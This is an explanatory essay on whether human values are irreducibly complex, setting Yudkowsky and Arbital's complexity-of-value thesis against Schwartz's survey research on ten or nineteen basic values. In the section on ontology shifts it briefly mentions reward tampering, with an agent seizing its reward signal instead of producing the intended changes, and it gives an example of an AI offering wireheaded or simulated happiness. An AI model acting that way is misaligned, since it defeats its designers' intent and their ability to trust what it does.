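# Human values: irreducibly complex, or reducible to a few dimensions?

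## What is the dispute about?

Human values are the things people care about for their own sake, such as health, friendship, freedom or knowledge, and the standards they use to judge what others do. Researchers in two fields describe them in ways that seem hard to reconcile. In AI research, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and those who follow him hold that people have many values, that these do not reduce to one another, and that no short rule sums them up. Psychologists who survey people about their values hold that a few dimensions organise them all.

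Yudkowsky's side makes its claim about a hypothetical programmer who must write down everything an AI is to aim for before switching it on, with no chance for the AI to go back to humans for further guidance. According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a reference site for AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), the goal would have to contain a large amount of data. Any goal that fits in a few lines would lead the AI to do things people would not accept. The article uses the example of the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which, on this view, nobody could encode in one page of Python. The list includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, love, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

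The work of Shalom Schwartz, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, illustrates the psychologists' claim most clearly. In *Basic Human Values*, he names ten basic values, including security, achievement and benevolence, and contends that virtually every item on the lists of values from different cultures fits under one of them. Two dimensions summarise how the ten relate to each other. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same range of values into nineteen. Other taxonomies (proposed lists of basic values or moral concerns and the relations among them) include moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. The number of dimensions or categories ranges from two to about twenty across these taxonomies.

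The two sides do not mean quite the same thing by "value", so it is not obvious that they disagree. Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, matters more to some people than to others, and serves as a guiding principle in life. He uses values to explain, for instance, why some Europeans agree more readily than others that gay people should live as they wish. For Yudkowsky's side, a value is whatever makes an outcome worth bringing about, and a description of it has to be exact enough for a machine to act on.

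### Goals that depend on a picture of the world

The answer matters partly because people and machines revise their beliefs about what the world contains, and their goals may not carry over to the new beliefs.

A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for the states an agent prefers. An agent is anything that acts to achieve a goal, whether a person or a program. People's preferences are too inconsistent to fit such a function exactly, so for humans it is an idealisation. For an artificial agent, it may be a piece of code that somebody wrote.

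The rule needs a way to describe the states it assigns numbers to. An ontology, as used here, is the set of entities, states and variables that an agent's model uses to describe the world. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* gives some familiar examples: chemistry has atoms, molecules and reactions, economics has agents, resources and trades, and psychology has minds, beliefs, memories and emotions. The same room has a different description in each, and a goal that is easy to state in one can be awkward or impossible to state in another.

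Suppose a householder in the 1780s wants her living room to hold plenty of caloric. Many chemists of her day believed that heat was caloric, a weightless fluid that flowed from hot bodies into cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. Her utility function has one input, the amount of caloric in the room, and its output rises with that amount up to some comfortable point. Physicists later abandoned caloric and explained heat as the disordered motion of particles. This replacement of one ontology by another is called an ontology shift. Read literally, her utility function can no longer be evaluated, because its only input does not appear in the new description of the room.

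Most people would tell her to light the fire anyway, because she wanted warmth, and warmth turns out to be moving particles. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that the sensible default is to keep valuing something under its new description when it turns out to consist of something else. The alternative is to conclude that nothing is worth warming because heat in the old sense doesn't exist.

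The default does not settle every case. Suppose the householder had also thought of caloric as a common stock, fixed in total, and had held it unfair to take more than her share. The new physics has no fixed stock of heat, so she can still want a warm room, but her worry about fairness no longer applies to anything. Arbital gives a different and harder case, in which people have always valued the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chili pepper as a single thing, "warmth", and then learn that the two have little in common physically. The physics does not determine whether both should keep the old value or only one.

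Peter de Blanc stated the problem in general form in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), written while he worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. A programmer writes a utility function over the states of an ontology that the programmer understands. The agent then learns more and comes to believe that a second ontology describes its surroundings better. The original function may have no definite meaning over the states of the second ontology, and the agent cannot plan towards its goal until it resolves this. De Blanc's example is an agent that has a classical picture of physics and must keep a region of space at a set temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but a quantum ontology may not refer to atoms at all.

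De Blanc considers two ways of avoiding the problem and rejects both. The first is to forbid the agent to change its ontology, but an agent that can never revise its model of the world is not very powerful. The second is to define the goal over the agent's raw sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way, maximising the values it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc objects that the people who build an agent want changes in the world, and the agent may find it easier to tamper with the reward signal than to bring about the changes it stands for. He proposes instead to translate the old utility function by mapping the states of the new model onto those of the old.

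Humans face the same difficulty. LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Motives and plans that made sense within a religious view of life can become obsolete or even meaningless, and the person has to rebuild their preferences from what is left.

### Why the number of values matters

A value concept is a concept used to state what an agent values. Caloric was one for the householder, and friendship and health are for most people. A value concept carries over when the agent can express it in the new ontology closely enough to guide choices as before. Each must be translated separately, and translating even one can be hard.

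The standard example, described in LessWrong's *ontology identification*, is an imaginary machine that exists only to make as much diamond as possible. This goal was chosen because it is easy to define precisely, by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the machine's designers knew about atoms but not about what lies inside them. When the machine discovers nuclear physics, the common-sense response would be to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons, but nobody has a general formula that would make it do so. The old definition also doesn't settle whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts, since carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. If "person" has to be defined as some arrangement of brain parts, people face a similar question about chimpanzees, whose brains have many but not all of the parts of a human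 brain.

The article concludes that if one crisp concept causes this much trouble, values in general will cause more. Beauty, honour, love and many other values have vaguer edges than diamond. A goal with forty value concepts could pose forty such problems, though probably fewer, since concepts share parts. Love, friendship and cooperation all involve persons, for example, so one good translation of "person" would help with all three. The length of the list still matters, because an agent built to serve human values would have very little to bring across an ontology shift if the psychologists' two dimensions were themselves the things people value, and a lot if Yudkowsky is right.

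### Kolmogorov complexity and dimension

The two fields also measure complexity differently. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, use the example of a string of ten thousand ones, which a one-line program can print by repeating "print 1" ten thousand times. Most of what varies in such a program is the number of repetitions, and ten thousand takes fourteen binary digits to write. A record of ten thousand fair coin tosses, by contrast, almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the record itself. Doubling the length of both strings adds one binary digit to the first program and about ten thousand to the second.

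The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, although for any two general-purpose languages the lengths differ by at most a fixed constant that is the same for every object. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that an exact figure for a single object means little. No program can compute the complexity of an arbitrary object either, and ordinary compression software gives only a rough estimate. So no one is likely to give an exact number of bits for human values. Yudkowsky's side asserts the complexity thesis, that no short rule specifies what humans value, with "short" meaning something like a page of code.

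A dimension, which psychologists also call a factor, is a statistical variable that summarises how people's answers to many questions vary together. Suppose a survey asks a thousand people how much they care about adventure, new ideas, obeying rules and keeping old customs. Suppose also that people who rate adventure highly tend to rate new ideas highly, and rules and customs low. A statistician could then guess each person's four answers fairly well from their position on one dimension, which runs from adventurous to conservative. This dimension resembles the one that Schwartz (2022) calls openness to change versus conservation. His other dimension runs from self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own success and power, to self-transcendence, concern for the welfare of others.

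A program in Kolmogorov's sense must reproduce its object exactly, while a dimension only needs to predict survey answers approximately. The number of dimensions a researcher finds in a survey can also depend on which test they use. *Validation of a Questionnaire Assessing Pregnant Women's Perspectives* describes a survey on childbirth for which two standard tests indicated three factors and another indicated only one.

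### Number, length and sensitivity

"How complex are human values?" combines questions that have separate answers. The simplest is how many items belong on a list of human values, and even that depends on how finely one divides them. Frankena's list has eighteen entries if one counts by semicolons, close to the nineteen values of Schwartz and colleagues. It has well over thirty if one counts nouns, because a single entry can contain several, such as "mutual affection, love, friendship, cooperation".

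Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest full specification of an agent's values, which can differ greatly from the number of things the agent wants. Suppose one agent wants ten thousand square tiles, one for each whole-number width from 1 to 10,000 millimetres. A single line specifies them all. Another agent wants only that a certain wall display a certain photograph, but the photograph takes millions of bits to describe. The complexity thesis is strictly about length. Arbital's phrase "intrinsic complexity" refers to a large number of independent facts about value that no simple rule generates, and specifying a single word on the list, such as "happiness", might require many of them.

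Sensitivity is how much worth an outcome loses when part of the specification is missing or slightly wrong. Yudkowsky's side holds that the loss is steep and calls this fragility. LessWrong's *complexity of value* defines fragility as a separate thesis from complexity and compares it to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not reach somebody who is 90% similar to your friend. In Arbital's example, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness may produce none of the value, rather than the 95% one might have expected.

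A specification's length doesn't determine how sensitive it is to errors. A phone number is short and every digit matters, whereas a photograph takes much more data to specify but would still show the same face with one pixel in twenty wrong. For an agent undergoing an ontology shift, this sensitivity could matter more than length. If three of the agent's forty value concepts fail to carry over, its goal will be somewhat worse if human values tolerate errors as a photograph does, but may be worthless if they are as sensitive as a phone number.

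## Why think human values cannot be compressed?

The complexity thesis has several conditions, and most disputes about it concern one of them. Arbital's article applies the thesis to an AI that must do the right thing "without further looking at humans", and sums it up as the claim that there is "no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". A meta solution tells the AI how to find the answer, for example by working out what people would want if they knew more and then doing that. The thesis doesn't rule out a short instruction of this kind. Under the thesis, however, a short, hand-written goal might not secure even 20% of the value that a good future could hold.

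Yudkowsky's side contrasts values with factual reasoning. Human brains evolved to find fruit and recognise poisonous snakes, yet they later worked out general relativity. They could do this because factual reasoning has a compact core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. An AI that learns to answer many kinds of factual question will probably acquire that core and do well on new kinds too. If values have no such core, an AI that handles three kinds of moral problem well may still fail on a fourth.

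Besides fragility, the thesis rests on intrinsic complexity and incompressibility, which are both claims about length. Intrinsic complexity means that there are many independent facts about value. Arbital's article illustrates it with a programmer who tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first proposes to fill the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction a human in a convincing simulation. The programmer then explains that relationships should be real and not hallucinated, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the programmer's answers adds something that the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

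Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to get around the complexity of human values with something short will fail. It covers attempts to reduce all values to one principle, such as pleasure for Jeremy Bentham or the compression of sensory data for the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It also covers short goals that leave out friendship or freedom but might, by luck, produce a world that people would like. A proof that values are complex would not by itself rule out such a goal. Arbital's article concedes that no single demonstration refutes every proposal of this kind.

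### The argument from Frankena's list

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, Frankena's list of intrinsic goods is one of the most comprehensive anyone has suggested. The argument that human values cannot be compressed begins with the observation that people seem to want everything on this list for its own sake.

One argument for shortening the list is that people want some of the entries only as means to others. They may value freedom, for example, only because free people are happier. Yudkowsky's side tests such claims by imagining an agent that cares only about happiness and has enormous power. A weak agent with the same goal might promote freedom, because a little more freedom makes people a little happier and it has no better option. A powerful one would do better by filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness, which wouldn't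 require freedom. Anyone who thinks that world lacks something because nobody in it is free must value freedom for more than the happiness it brings. Yudkowsky's side claims that most other attempts to reduce one entry to another fail in the same way, once somebody looks for a way to reach the supposed end without the supposed means.

This gives several separate values, but several values could still fit on a page. So the argument also needs the premise that many individual values on the list have no short definition that separates their worthwhile forms from their worthless ones. The conversation about happiness supports that premise, but the length of the list doesn't.

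Frankena himself drew a different conclusion from his list. In *Ethics*, he presented the entries as candidates that philosophers review when they ask what it is rational to desire for its own sake. He noted that the entries overlap and that people who reviewed them had ended up with much shorter lists. The British philosopher W. D. Ross kept knowledge, pleasure, virtue and the distribution of happiness according to desert. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, kept only pleasure. Frankena thought that truth and beauty are not good in themselves, although knowing truth and contemplating beauty can be. He thought such experiences are good because they involve pleasure or satisfaction, some kind of excellence, or both. He considered the pattern of a whole life, such as its harmony, separately.

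The philosopher whose list illustrates irreducibility reduced most of it to two factors, satisfaction and excellence, but these are not a short specification. By excellence he meant success by some standard appropriate to the activity, and the standards for gymnastics, history and painting have little in common. He also thought nobody could measure the different kinds of satisfaction, such as contentment and beatitude, on a single scale. A programmer given only the two factors would still have to supply all of those standards and a way to weigh the kinds of satisfaction against each other.

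### The evolutionary argument

In the 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explains why people would have so many unrelated wants. Natural selection favours genes by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, including copies passed on by its relatives. In principle, an animal could care only about this fitness. It would need no separate urge to eat, because it would know that starving animals leave no offspring, and it would have no reason to use contraception.

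Yudkowsky argues that no animal evolved to pursue inclusive genetic fitness as its only goal because brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any brain could reason about distant consequences. No animal could work out that eating fat in the autumn would help it survive the winter and mate in the spring. Genes that made fat taste good spread anyway, because the taste affected behaviour immediately and was reliably, if distantly, connected with reproduction. Other genes produced rewards for building nests, driving off competitors, helping siblings and forming alliances. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get the things their brains already rewarded. Adding a planner to the existing brain was a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around inclusive genetic fitness, a concept that nobody had until the twentieth century.

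People therefore want the things that were once associated with reproduction, whether or not they still are. Yudkowsky writes, "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." For example, people eat chocolate, have sex with birth control and listen to Bach on CD.

This explains well why humans have many motives, which don't reduce to a wish for descendants. It is weaker evidence about how long a specification of human values would be, because "a thousand" is a figure of speech and the argument doesn't show how much data it would take to describe each shard. The argument mostly removes a reason to expect simplicity. Someone who knew only that a single criterion shaped human brains might guess that humans have a single goal, and the essay shows why that guess would be wrong.

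### The counting argument

Most strings of data have no shorter description, and Arbital's article offers this as a mathematical reason to expect attempts at compression to fail. A string of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 binary digits, so there are 2^8000 such strings. There are only 2^7920 programs of 990 bytes, and each prints at most one string. Together they can therefore print at most 2^-80 of the 1,000-byte strings, which is less than one in a million billion billion, and programs shorter than 990 bytes add almost nothing to that. The article gives the proportion as fewer than one in 1,024, which is true but much too loose a bound, because it is roughly the figure for saving ten binary digits, and ten bytes is eighty. Programs of 10 bytes can print only about one in 2^7920 of the 1,000-byte strings.

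The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to human values only if their specification resembles a randomly chosen string of the same length. Almost all strings of that length are noise and specify nothing. Strings that mean something to people tend to contain patterns, and ordinary compression software shrinks English prose to less than half its size. The argument would also lead one to expect that the rules of good factual reasoning cannot be compressed, yet Yudkowsky's side believes they have a compact core.

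A more careful version drops the random draw. Of all the goals an agent could have, very few are simple and abstract. A human would have one of those few only if the brain were tidily designed around a single explicit goal, and the brain is full of accidental complications. On this view, expecting all of it to amount to a simple goal is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and form a regular grid, so the claim needs strong evidence. Critics answer that simplicity is not rare everywhere, since much of mathematics is simple, so proponents have to show that minds are different. The evolutionary argument gives a reason to think they are, and counting strings adds very little to it.

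### Would the complexity survive reflection?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long taken part in these debates, accepts that people's apparent values are complex but questions whether their actual values are. By actual values he means those that people would endorse in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting their particular judgements and general principles until the two fit together. Much of what evolution left in the brain may be mere behaviour that people would disown. For example, some people with Tourette syndrome curse at random, and some people get addicted to gambling very easily. Both tendencies add to the complexity of human brains, but neither obviously belongs in an account of what is worth wanting.

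Dai tried this on boredom, which Yudkowsky thinks a good future should keep. Dai felt boredom as an emotion but saw no clear reason to adopt it as a value. When he asked himself why a future without boredom put him off, he found an aversion to things that look too easy. He suspected that this aversion had to do with showing other people that he liked a challenge, and he did not want to base his values on that.

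Most people would probably not go as far as Dai. They would want to keep their sympathy for other conscious beings however long they thought about it, though Dai reported that his own reasons for even that became unclear. This difference may depend on where people start, with those who guard against oversimplification ending up with a longer list of values than those who prefer simple principles. If so, reflective equilibrium doesn't give a single answer to how complex human values are.

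Another reply is that even theories known for their simplicity need a lot of detail to specify. Someone who concludes, after reflection, that we should "maximise pleasure" must still decide whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, and whether a program feels ten times the pleasure when the number in its reward register is ten times larger. They must also decide whether to maximise total or average pleasure, and how the principle applies if the universe is infinite. Utilitarians have written about such questions for decades without producing a version precise enough to program. Dai answers that until recently they had little motive to be so precise. The reply suggests that both human values and a pleasure-maximiser's would be hard to fit into one page of code, though it doesn't show that human values are much more complex.

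Dai's objection shows that the evolutionary argument is not a proof. The history of the brain explains why people have many motives, but showing that they would keep most of them takes a further argument. Arbital's article concedes a similar point, that nobody can definitely establish the thesis without first settling what makes a value judgement correct.

### Complex values and simple futures

Dai has also argued that complex values need not lead to a complex future. He imagines an alien that has all of a typical human's values and one more, an overriding wish to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure. While the alien can't fulfill that wish, it behaves much like a human. But if it gives its values to a very powerful AI, the AI makes the universe uniform, even though those values are at least as complex as a human's.

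Humans may resemble the alien more than they realise. Many human wants can be fully met when resources are plentiful, because a person can enjoy only so much food or so many friends. A few wants may have no such limit, and given the resources of a galaxy, those few would determine most of what happened. In an invented example, friendship and adventure can each add at most 100 points to a future, while every new discovery adds one point without limit. In a future with a million discoveries, an AI that ignored friendship and adventure would lose 200 points out of 1,000,200.

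This directly challenges the thesis, which denies that a short goal could secure even an adequate share of the available value. If only a few values grow with resources, an AI that had just those might secure nearly all of it. Dai adds the condition that the total must be the sum of the separate values. If the total is instead the points for discovery multiplied by the points for friendship, an AI that left friendship at zero would achieve nothing. He did not claim to know which human values keep growing, and the ones that do would still have to be defined exactly in code, which is no easier for "discovery" than for "friendship".

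### Short generators

The shortest program for an object can produce it indirectly, so a long list of values could have a short generator. The criterion of natural selection fits in a sentence and, on Yudkowsky's own account, gave rise to everything people want. But it doesn't specify human values on its own, because it also gave rise to foxes and rabbits. A program that used it to generate human values would also need a description of the environments in which human ancestors lived, or a way of recognising humans among everything that evolved. Either would make the program longer.

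Arbital's article considers the extreme possibility that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, with only 100 internal states could pick out human values by re-running entire evolutionary histories. It would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species until it found one that resembled humanity. The article objects to this machine because running it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and would mean creating and destroying minds on an enormous scale, not because of its length.

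For this reason, the article's most careful version of the thesis is that builders using workable and acceptable methods cannot write down a short goal and know that it is reliable. The article also makes a looser and stronger claim, that the things people want AIs to want are complicated in the Kolmogorov sense. Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of how long a program runs or whom it harms, so if the 100-state machine exists, human values are simple by that measure, even if, as the article argues, nobody could use that simplicity.

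The human genome is a less exotic generator. It has about three billion letters, and storing each takes two bits, for a total of roughly 750 megabytes. People can't inherit more information about their values than that through the genome, and they probably inherit far less, since most of the genome has little to do with what anyone wants. Perhaps they inherit only a few drives and a way of learning, which might take up very little space. But these produce an adult's idea of friendship only after a childhood among other people, so a program that produced the adult's values from scratch would need a record of that childhood or a way to simulate it. An AI that could observe people wouldn't need this information built in, but the thesis excludes such observation with the condition "without further looking at humans".

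### Can people value what they cannot comprehend?

Another argument for a limit on the complexity of human values is that people can prefer one thing to another only if they can consider both. Their values therefore cannot be more complicated than they can comprehend. Defenders of this argument add that the features that make things easy or hard to comprehend are fairly simple, so an AI that knew those features could avoid affecting anything people might care about, even without a full list.

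Critics reply that people constantly evaluate things by means they don't understand. People can tell that a song is beautiful without knowing how their brains reached that verdict. A person can taste and rank a hundred dishes without being able to say what would make the next one good. The further an AI moves from the cases people have judged, the less those judgements help it. Defenders answer that comprehension, as they define it, doesn't require knowing the underlying mechanism. On their definition, a caveman understands his spear if he knows how it behaves in normal use, even though he has never heard of atoms.

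If comprehension includes everything the brain does when it judges a song, then the limit certainly exists, but it is too high to threaten the complexity thesis, because a human brain holds vastly more data than a page of code. Also, people can recognize something easily even if no short rule describes it. Small children can point to the cat in a picture, but no programmer has written by hand a rule that does the same.

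### One value or many?

Philosophers have disagreed for much longer about whether all values reduce to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines monism as the view that there is a single ultimate value, and pluralism as the view that there are several, which do not reduce to each other or to some "supervalue". Nearly everyone agrees that many different things have value. According to Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, the dispute is about what makes them good. A hedonist can enjoy both coffee and logic and remain a monist, because he explains the worth of each by the pleasure in it.

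Thomas Hurka defends pluralism in *Value Theory* (2014). He sees no reason why the facts about value should be austere, and finds it more credible that there is an "immense variety" of plausible values and ways to combine them. He thinks some of these can be unified to a degree, but finds it hard to see all of them reducing to one. Heathwood describes an earlier test from Ross, which compares two universes with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones. If the virtuous universe is better, pleasure is not the only good. The test then compares two universes with equal virtue, and if one full of pleasure is better than one full of pain, virtue is not the only good either.

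In *Because it feels good* (2012), Ole Martin Moen, a defender of hedonism, answers such intuitions with what he calls the cluster challenge. He argues that the other supposed goods, such as knowledge, freedom and virtue, all regularly serve as means to pleasure, which would be a strange coincidence if they were valuable for unrelated reasons. Yudkowsky's side can reply that the powerful agent that cares only about happiness would reach its goal without any of the three. But a determined hedonist can accept that result and say that a world of blissful brains would be the best world, however unappealing it looks to us, because the test shows only what most people want and can't show that they are right to want it.

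Hedonists can use the evolutionary argument too. Heathwood reports the suggestion that believing in the intrinsic worth of knowledge or friendship may have given people an advantage, whether or not the belief was true. He warns that an argument like this threatens every intuition about value, including the intuition that pleasure is good. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu argues that pleasure can be exempted because people learn that it is good through introspection, which is a reliable way to form beliefs about experience.

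Monists also object that a list of basic goods doesn't explain why these goods are on it and others are not. If pluralists name a feature that all the entries share, that feature begins to look like the one real good. Heathwood notes that pluralists can ask monists the same question, and monists may find it no easier to explain why only pleasure is on the list. The philosopher Patricia Marino, whose reply appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, denies that an explanation with fewer principles is a better one. If there are several values, the true explanation has to mention them.

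Settling the debate between monists and pluralists would not settle the complexity thesis, which concerns the length of a specification, not the number of ultimate values. A pluralist with three clearly defined values would have a short specification, while a monist whose single value is pleasure may need a long one, since it is not clear that "pleasure" names one thing. The mismatch between the number of values and the length of the specification is greatest in the theory that whatever a person desires is good because the person desires it. The encyclopedia's example is someone, P, who desires hot baths, doughnuts and knowledge, and ranks them differently as circumstances change. The theory has one source of value and fits in a sentence, but an AI that had to apply it without observing P would need a full description of how P's ranking changes.

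## How many basic values does survey research find?

Psychologists who study values use Schwartz's theory more than any other. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality measures, identified 34 articles that used it and ten that used moral foundations theory. Researchers using Schwartz's theory find between two and nineteen values, depending on what they ask and how finely they divide the answers.

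### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz published the theory in 1992. He argued that people everywhere have to meet their biological needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups alive, and that every basic value serves at least one of these requirements. He arranged his ten values in a circle.

Self-direction (independent thought and action) sits next to stimulation (excitement, novelty and challenge), and both belong to a group called openness to change. Hedonism (pleasure for oneself) lies between that group and self-enhancement, which contains achievement (success by social standards) and power (status, and control over people and resources). After power comes the conservation group, which contains security, conformity (not upsetting others or breaking social rules) and tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion). The last group, self-transcendence, contains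 benevolence towards people one knows and universalism, a concern for all people and for nature. Universalism sits beside self-direction, which closes the circle.

Neighbouring values have similar aims, so a single action can often serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. A student who defies a teacher acts on self-direction, and perhaps stimulation, but against conformity. This arrangement makes the theory more testable than a plain list. An attitude that is common among people who prize tradition should also be fairly common among those who prize conformity or security, and less common among those who prize self-direction.

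Schwartz compared the circle of values to the range of colours, which has no natural boundaries. As Schwartz and colleagues recall, he wrote in 1992 that his way of dividing the circle "is arbitrary" and that a later theory might replace that division. So he never claimed to have discovered that people have exactly ten values.

### From answers to a map

Schwartz built his first questionnaire on a list of 36 values that the psychologist Milton Rokeach had drawn up in the 1970s. Respondents rated 56 or 57 short items, such as "freedom", each with a few words of explanation. In a later version, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of people, such as a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and rate how similar each person is to themselves on a six-point scale. Some respondents rate almost everything highly, so researchers usually subtract each person's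 average rating from each of their answers to find out what matters most to them.

The circle comes from a procedure called multidimensional scaling, which turns correlations into distances on a map. In an invented example, ratings of adventure and new ideas have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and each has a correlation of −0.3 with obeying rules. The program places adventure and new ideas close together and rules far from both. With 48 items there are 1,128 pairs, and a flat map can't get every distance right. The program therefore moves the points around until the remaining mismatch, called stress, is as small as it can make it:

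stress = √[ Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² ]

Here d is the distance between two items on the map, and d̂ is the nearest distance that would keep the pairs in the right order, with more strongly correlated items closer together. A stress of zero means a perfect fit. The main map Schwartz and colleagues published in 2012 had a stress of 0.19, so it distorts some of the relationships.

The program plots only the points, and researchers then draw lines around the items they think express the same value. They also have to decide what to do with an item that lands in different places in different samples. Health, for example, fell outside the security region, where the theory puts it, in 45% of 255 samples. Schwartz and colleagues suspected that health is a further value whose meaning varies between cultures, but they did not add it to their list.

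Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, tried to sort Rokeach's 36 items into Schwartz's ten values, using data from a long-running Dutch survey. They list "true friendship" among the items that Schwartz's own survey excludes, and name six values it could belong to. They also set aside happiness because they class it as an emotion or a concept, and "the family" because its meaning was ambiguous. They got usable measures of eight of the ten values. A short list of basic values can therefore leave out things that many people care about, because those things fit several categories or don't meet the definition of a value.

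### What factor analysis adds

Multidimensional scaling relies heavily on the researcher's visual judgement. It may also be biased towards producing circles, according to earlier work cited in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012). Confirmatory factor analysis is a stricter test because researchers state in advance which items belong to which value and then check whether the answers fit.

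The model treats each answer as the sum of two parts:

answer = loading × strength of the value + error

An item's loading measures how closely the item follows the value. Suppose, with invented figures, that two items about power have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7. If nothing but power connects them, their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If power and achievement have a correlation of 0.5, and an achievement item has a loading of 0.6, that item's correlation with the first power item should be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the correlation between those two items in the survey is 0.5 instead, at least one of them probably expresses something the model doesn't include.

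Researchers compare the predicted correlations with the observed ones and summarise the match in fit indices. One of these, the comparative fit index, is 0 when a model fits no better than assuming the items are unrelated, and 1 when it fits perfectly. Schwartz and colleagues treated 0.90 as the minimum for a reasonable fit.

### From ten values to nineteen

Some of the original ten values combined aims that can relate differently to people's opinions. The security value, for example, covered both social order and one's own safety. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about social order were more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, but caring about their own safety made no difference.

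In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues expanded the ten values to nineteen. They divided six of the ten into thirteen narrower values. For example, security became personal and societal security, and universalism became tolerance, concern for equality and justice, and protection of nature. They kept the other four, narrowing some of the definitions, and added humility and "face", which means protecting one's public image. They wrote three questions for each of the nineteen values and gave them to 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries. These were convenience samples, and almost two-thirds of the respondents were university students.

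The nineteen-value model did not fit well enough at first. Its comparative fit index was 0.87 for the samples that used a six-point answer scale and 0.84 for those that used an eleven-point scale. The researchers then dropped nine of the 57 questions and moved one, about loyalty, to a different value. This raised the figures to 0.915 and 0.892, so only the six-point samples passed the threshold for adequate fit. Because the researchers based these changes on the same answers, some improvement was to be expected, and the result needed checking in new samples.

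The maps gave similar results. The map for the six-point samples separated seventeen values but mixed humility with the wish not to upset others. The map for the eleven-point samples separated all nineteen. In the individual samples, an average of 17.8 values had their own region, although the rule for counting a region was lenient. The order around the circle was mostly as predicted, but benevolence and universalism swapped places in all 15 samples. The researchers suggested that protecting nature had become a social norm and a response to threat, which would move universalism closer to conservation, but they had no definitive explanation.

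The nineteen values also overlap less than a circle with two axes might suggest. Judging from the average and spread of the correlations that the researchers report for the six-point samples, scores on one value typically account for less than a tenth of the variation in another. Some neighbouring values are much more closely related, but a person's position on two axes still leaves much of the variation in the nineteen scores unexplained.

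### Do nineteen values predict more than ten?

Schwartz and colleagues also tested whether the finer division helped to predict opinions, such as the belief that it is hard to get ahead in life without lots of money. The broad values explained 14.3% of the differences between respondents, and the narrower ones explained 16.5%. Both models used six values, so the improvement didn't come from adding more. However, the strongest predictor in the narrower model was the wish for power through wealth, and people who want to be rich would be expected to think money matters.

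The other opinion was that gay couples should have the same rights as married couples. The share of variation explained for this opinion rose from 13.0% to 15.3%, with two more predictors in the narrower model. These gains are modest, and most of the variation remained unexplained even with nineteen values available as predictors.

The narrower values were more useful for showing which part of a broad value was responsible for a result. In an earlier Italian sample, universalism was slightly more important to older people, with a correlation of 0.09. In the 2012 Italian sample, older people cared more about protecting nature (a correlation of 0.26) and about equality and justice (0.17), but less about tolerance (−0.13). A single universalism score would have hidden these differences.

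### The case for seven or fifteen

Other researchers found different numbers of values in Schwartz's questionnaires. Knoppen and Saris (2009) report in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values* that earlier factor analyses of the European Social Survey, which used only 21 questions, could separate just four of the ten values. Those analysts suggested merging the other six in pairs, which would leave seven values.

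Knoppen and Saris thought the questions caused the problem. Schwartz had chosen them to cover as much of each value as possible, so questions about the same value could differ widely. In the 40-item version, two of the power questions are about controlling people, while the third is about being rich. Someone might want to be rich as a sign of success without wanting to control anybody. On Schwartz's map, one of the power questions lies closer to the achievement questions than to another power question.

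Researchers tested the ten-value model on 395 students at a German university, and it clearly failed to fit the data. Its comparative fit index was 0.83, and a program that checks such models for errors flagged 78 possible ones. After further analysis, including a second sample of 321 students, the researchers proposed fifteen more specific values. For example, they split achievement into achieving goals and gaining recognition, and separated autonomy of thought from autonomy of action.

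The fifteen-value and nineteen-value lists have much in common, and some of the differences come from the questions asked. The 40-item questionnaire contained nothing about protecting one's public image, so Knoppen and Saris could not have found face as a separate value. The disagreement over achievement is more substantive. Three factor analyses had divided it in two, but Schwartz and colleagues kept it whole because the two parts were highly correlated and didn't match the distinction they had expected. Researchers can measure how strongly two groups of answers are related, but they must also decide how strong a relation makes them one value.

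The older data seem to contain more than ten distinguishable values. *Applying the Refined Values Theory to Past Data* (2013) analyzes answers to the 40 questions from 7,352 people in 13 countries, and it too separates several of the narrower values.

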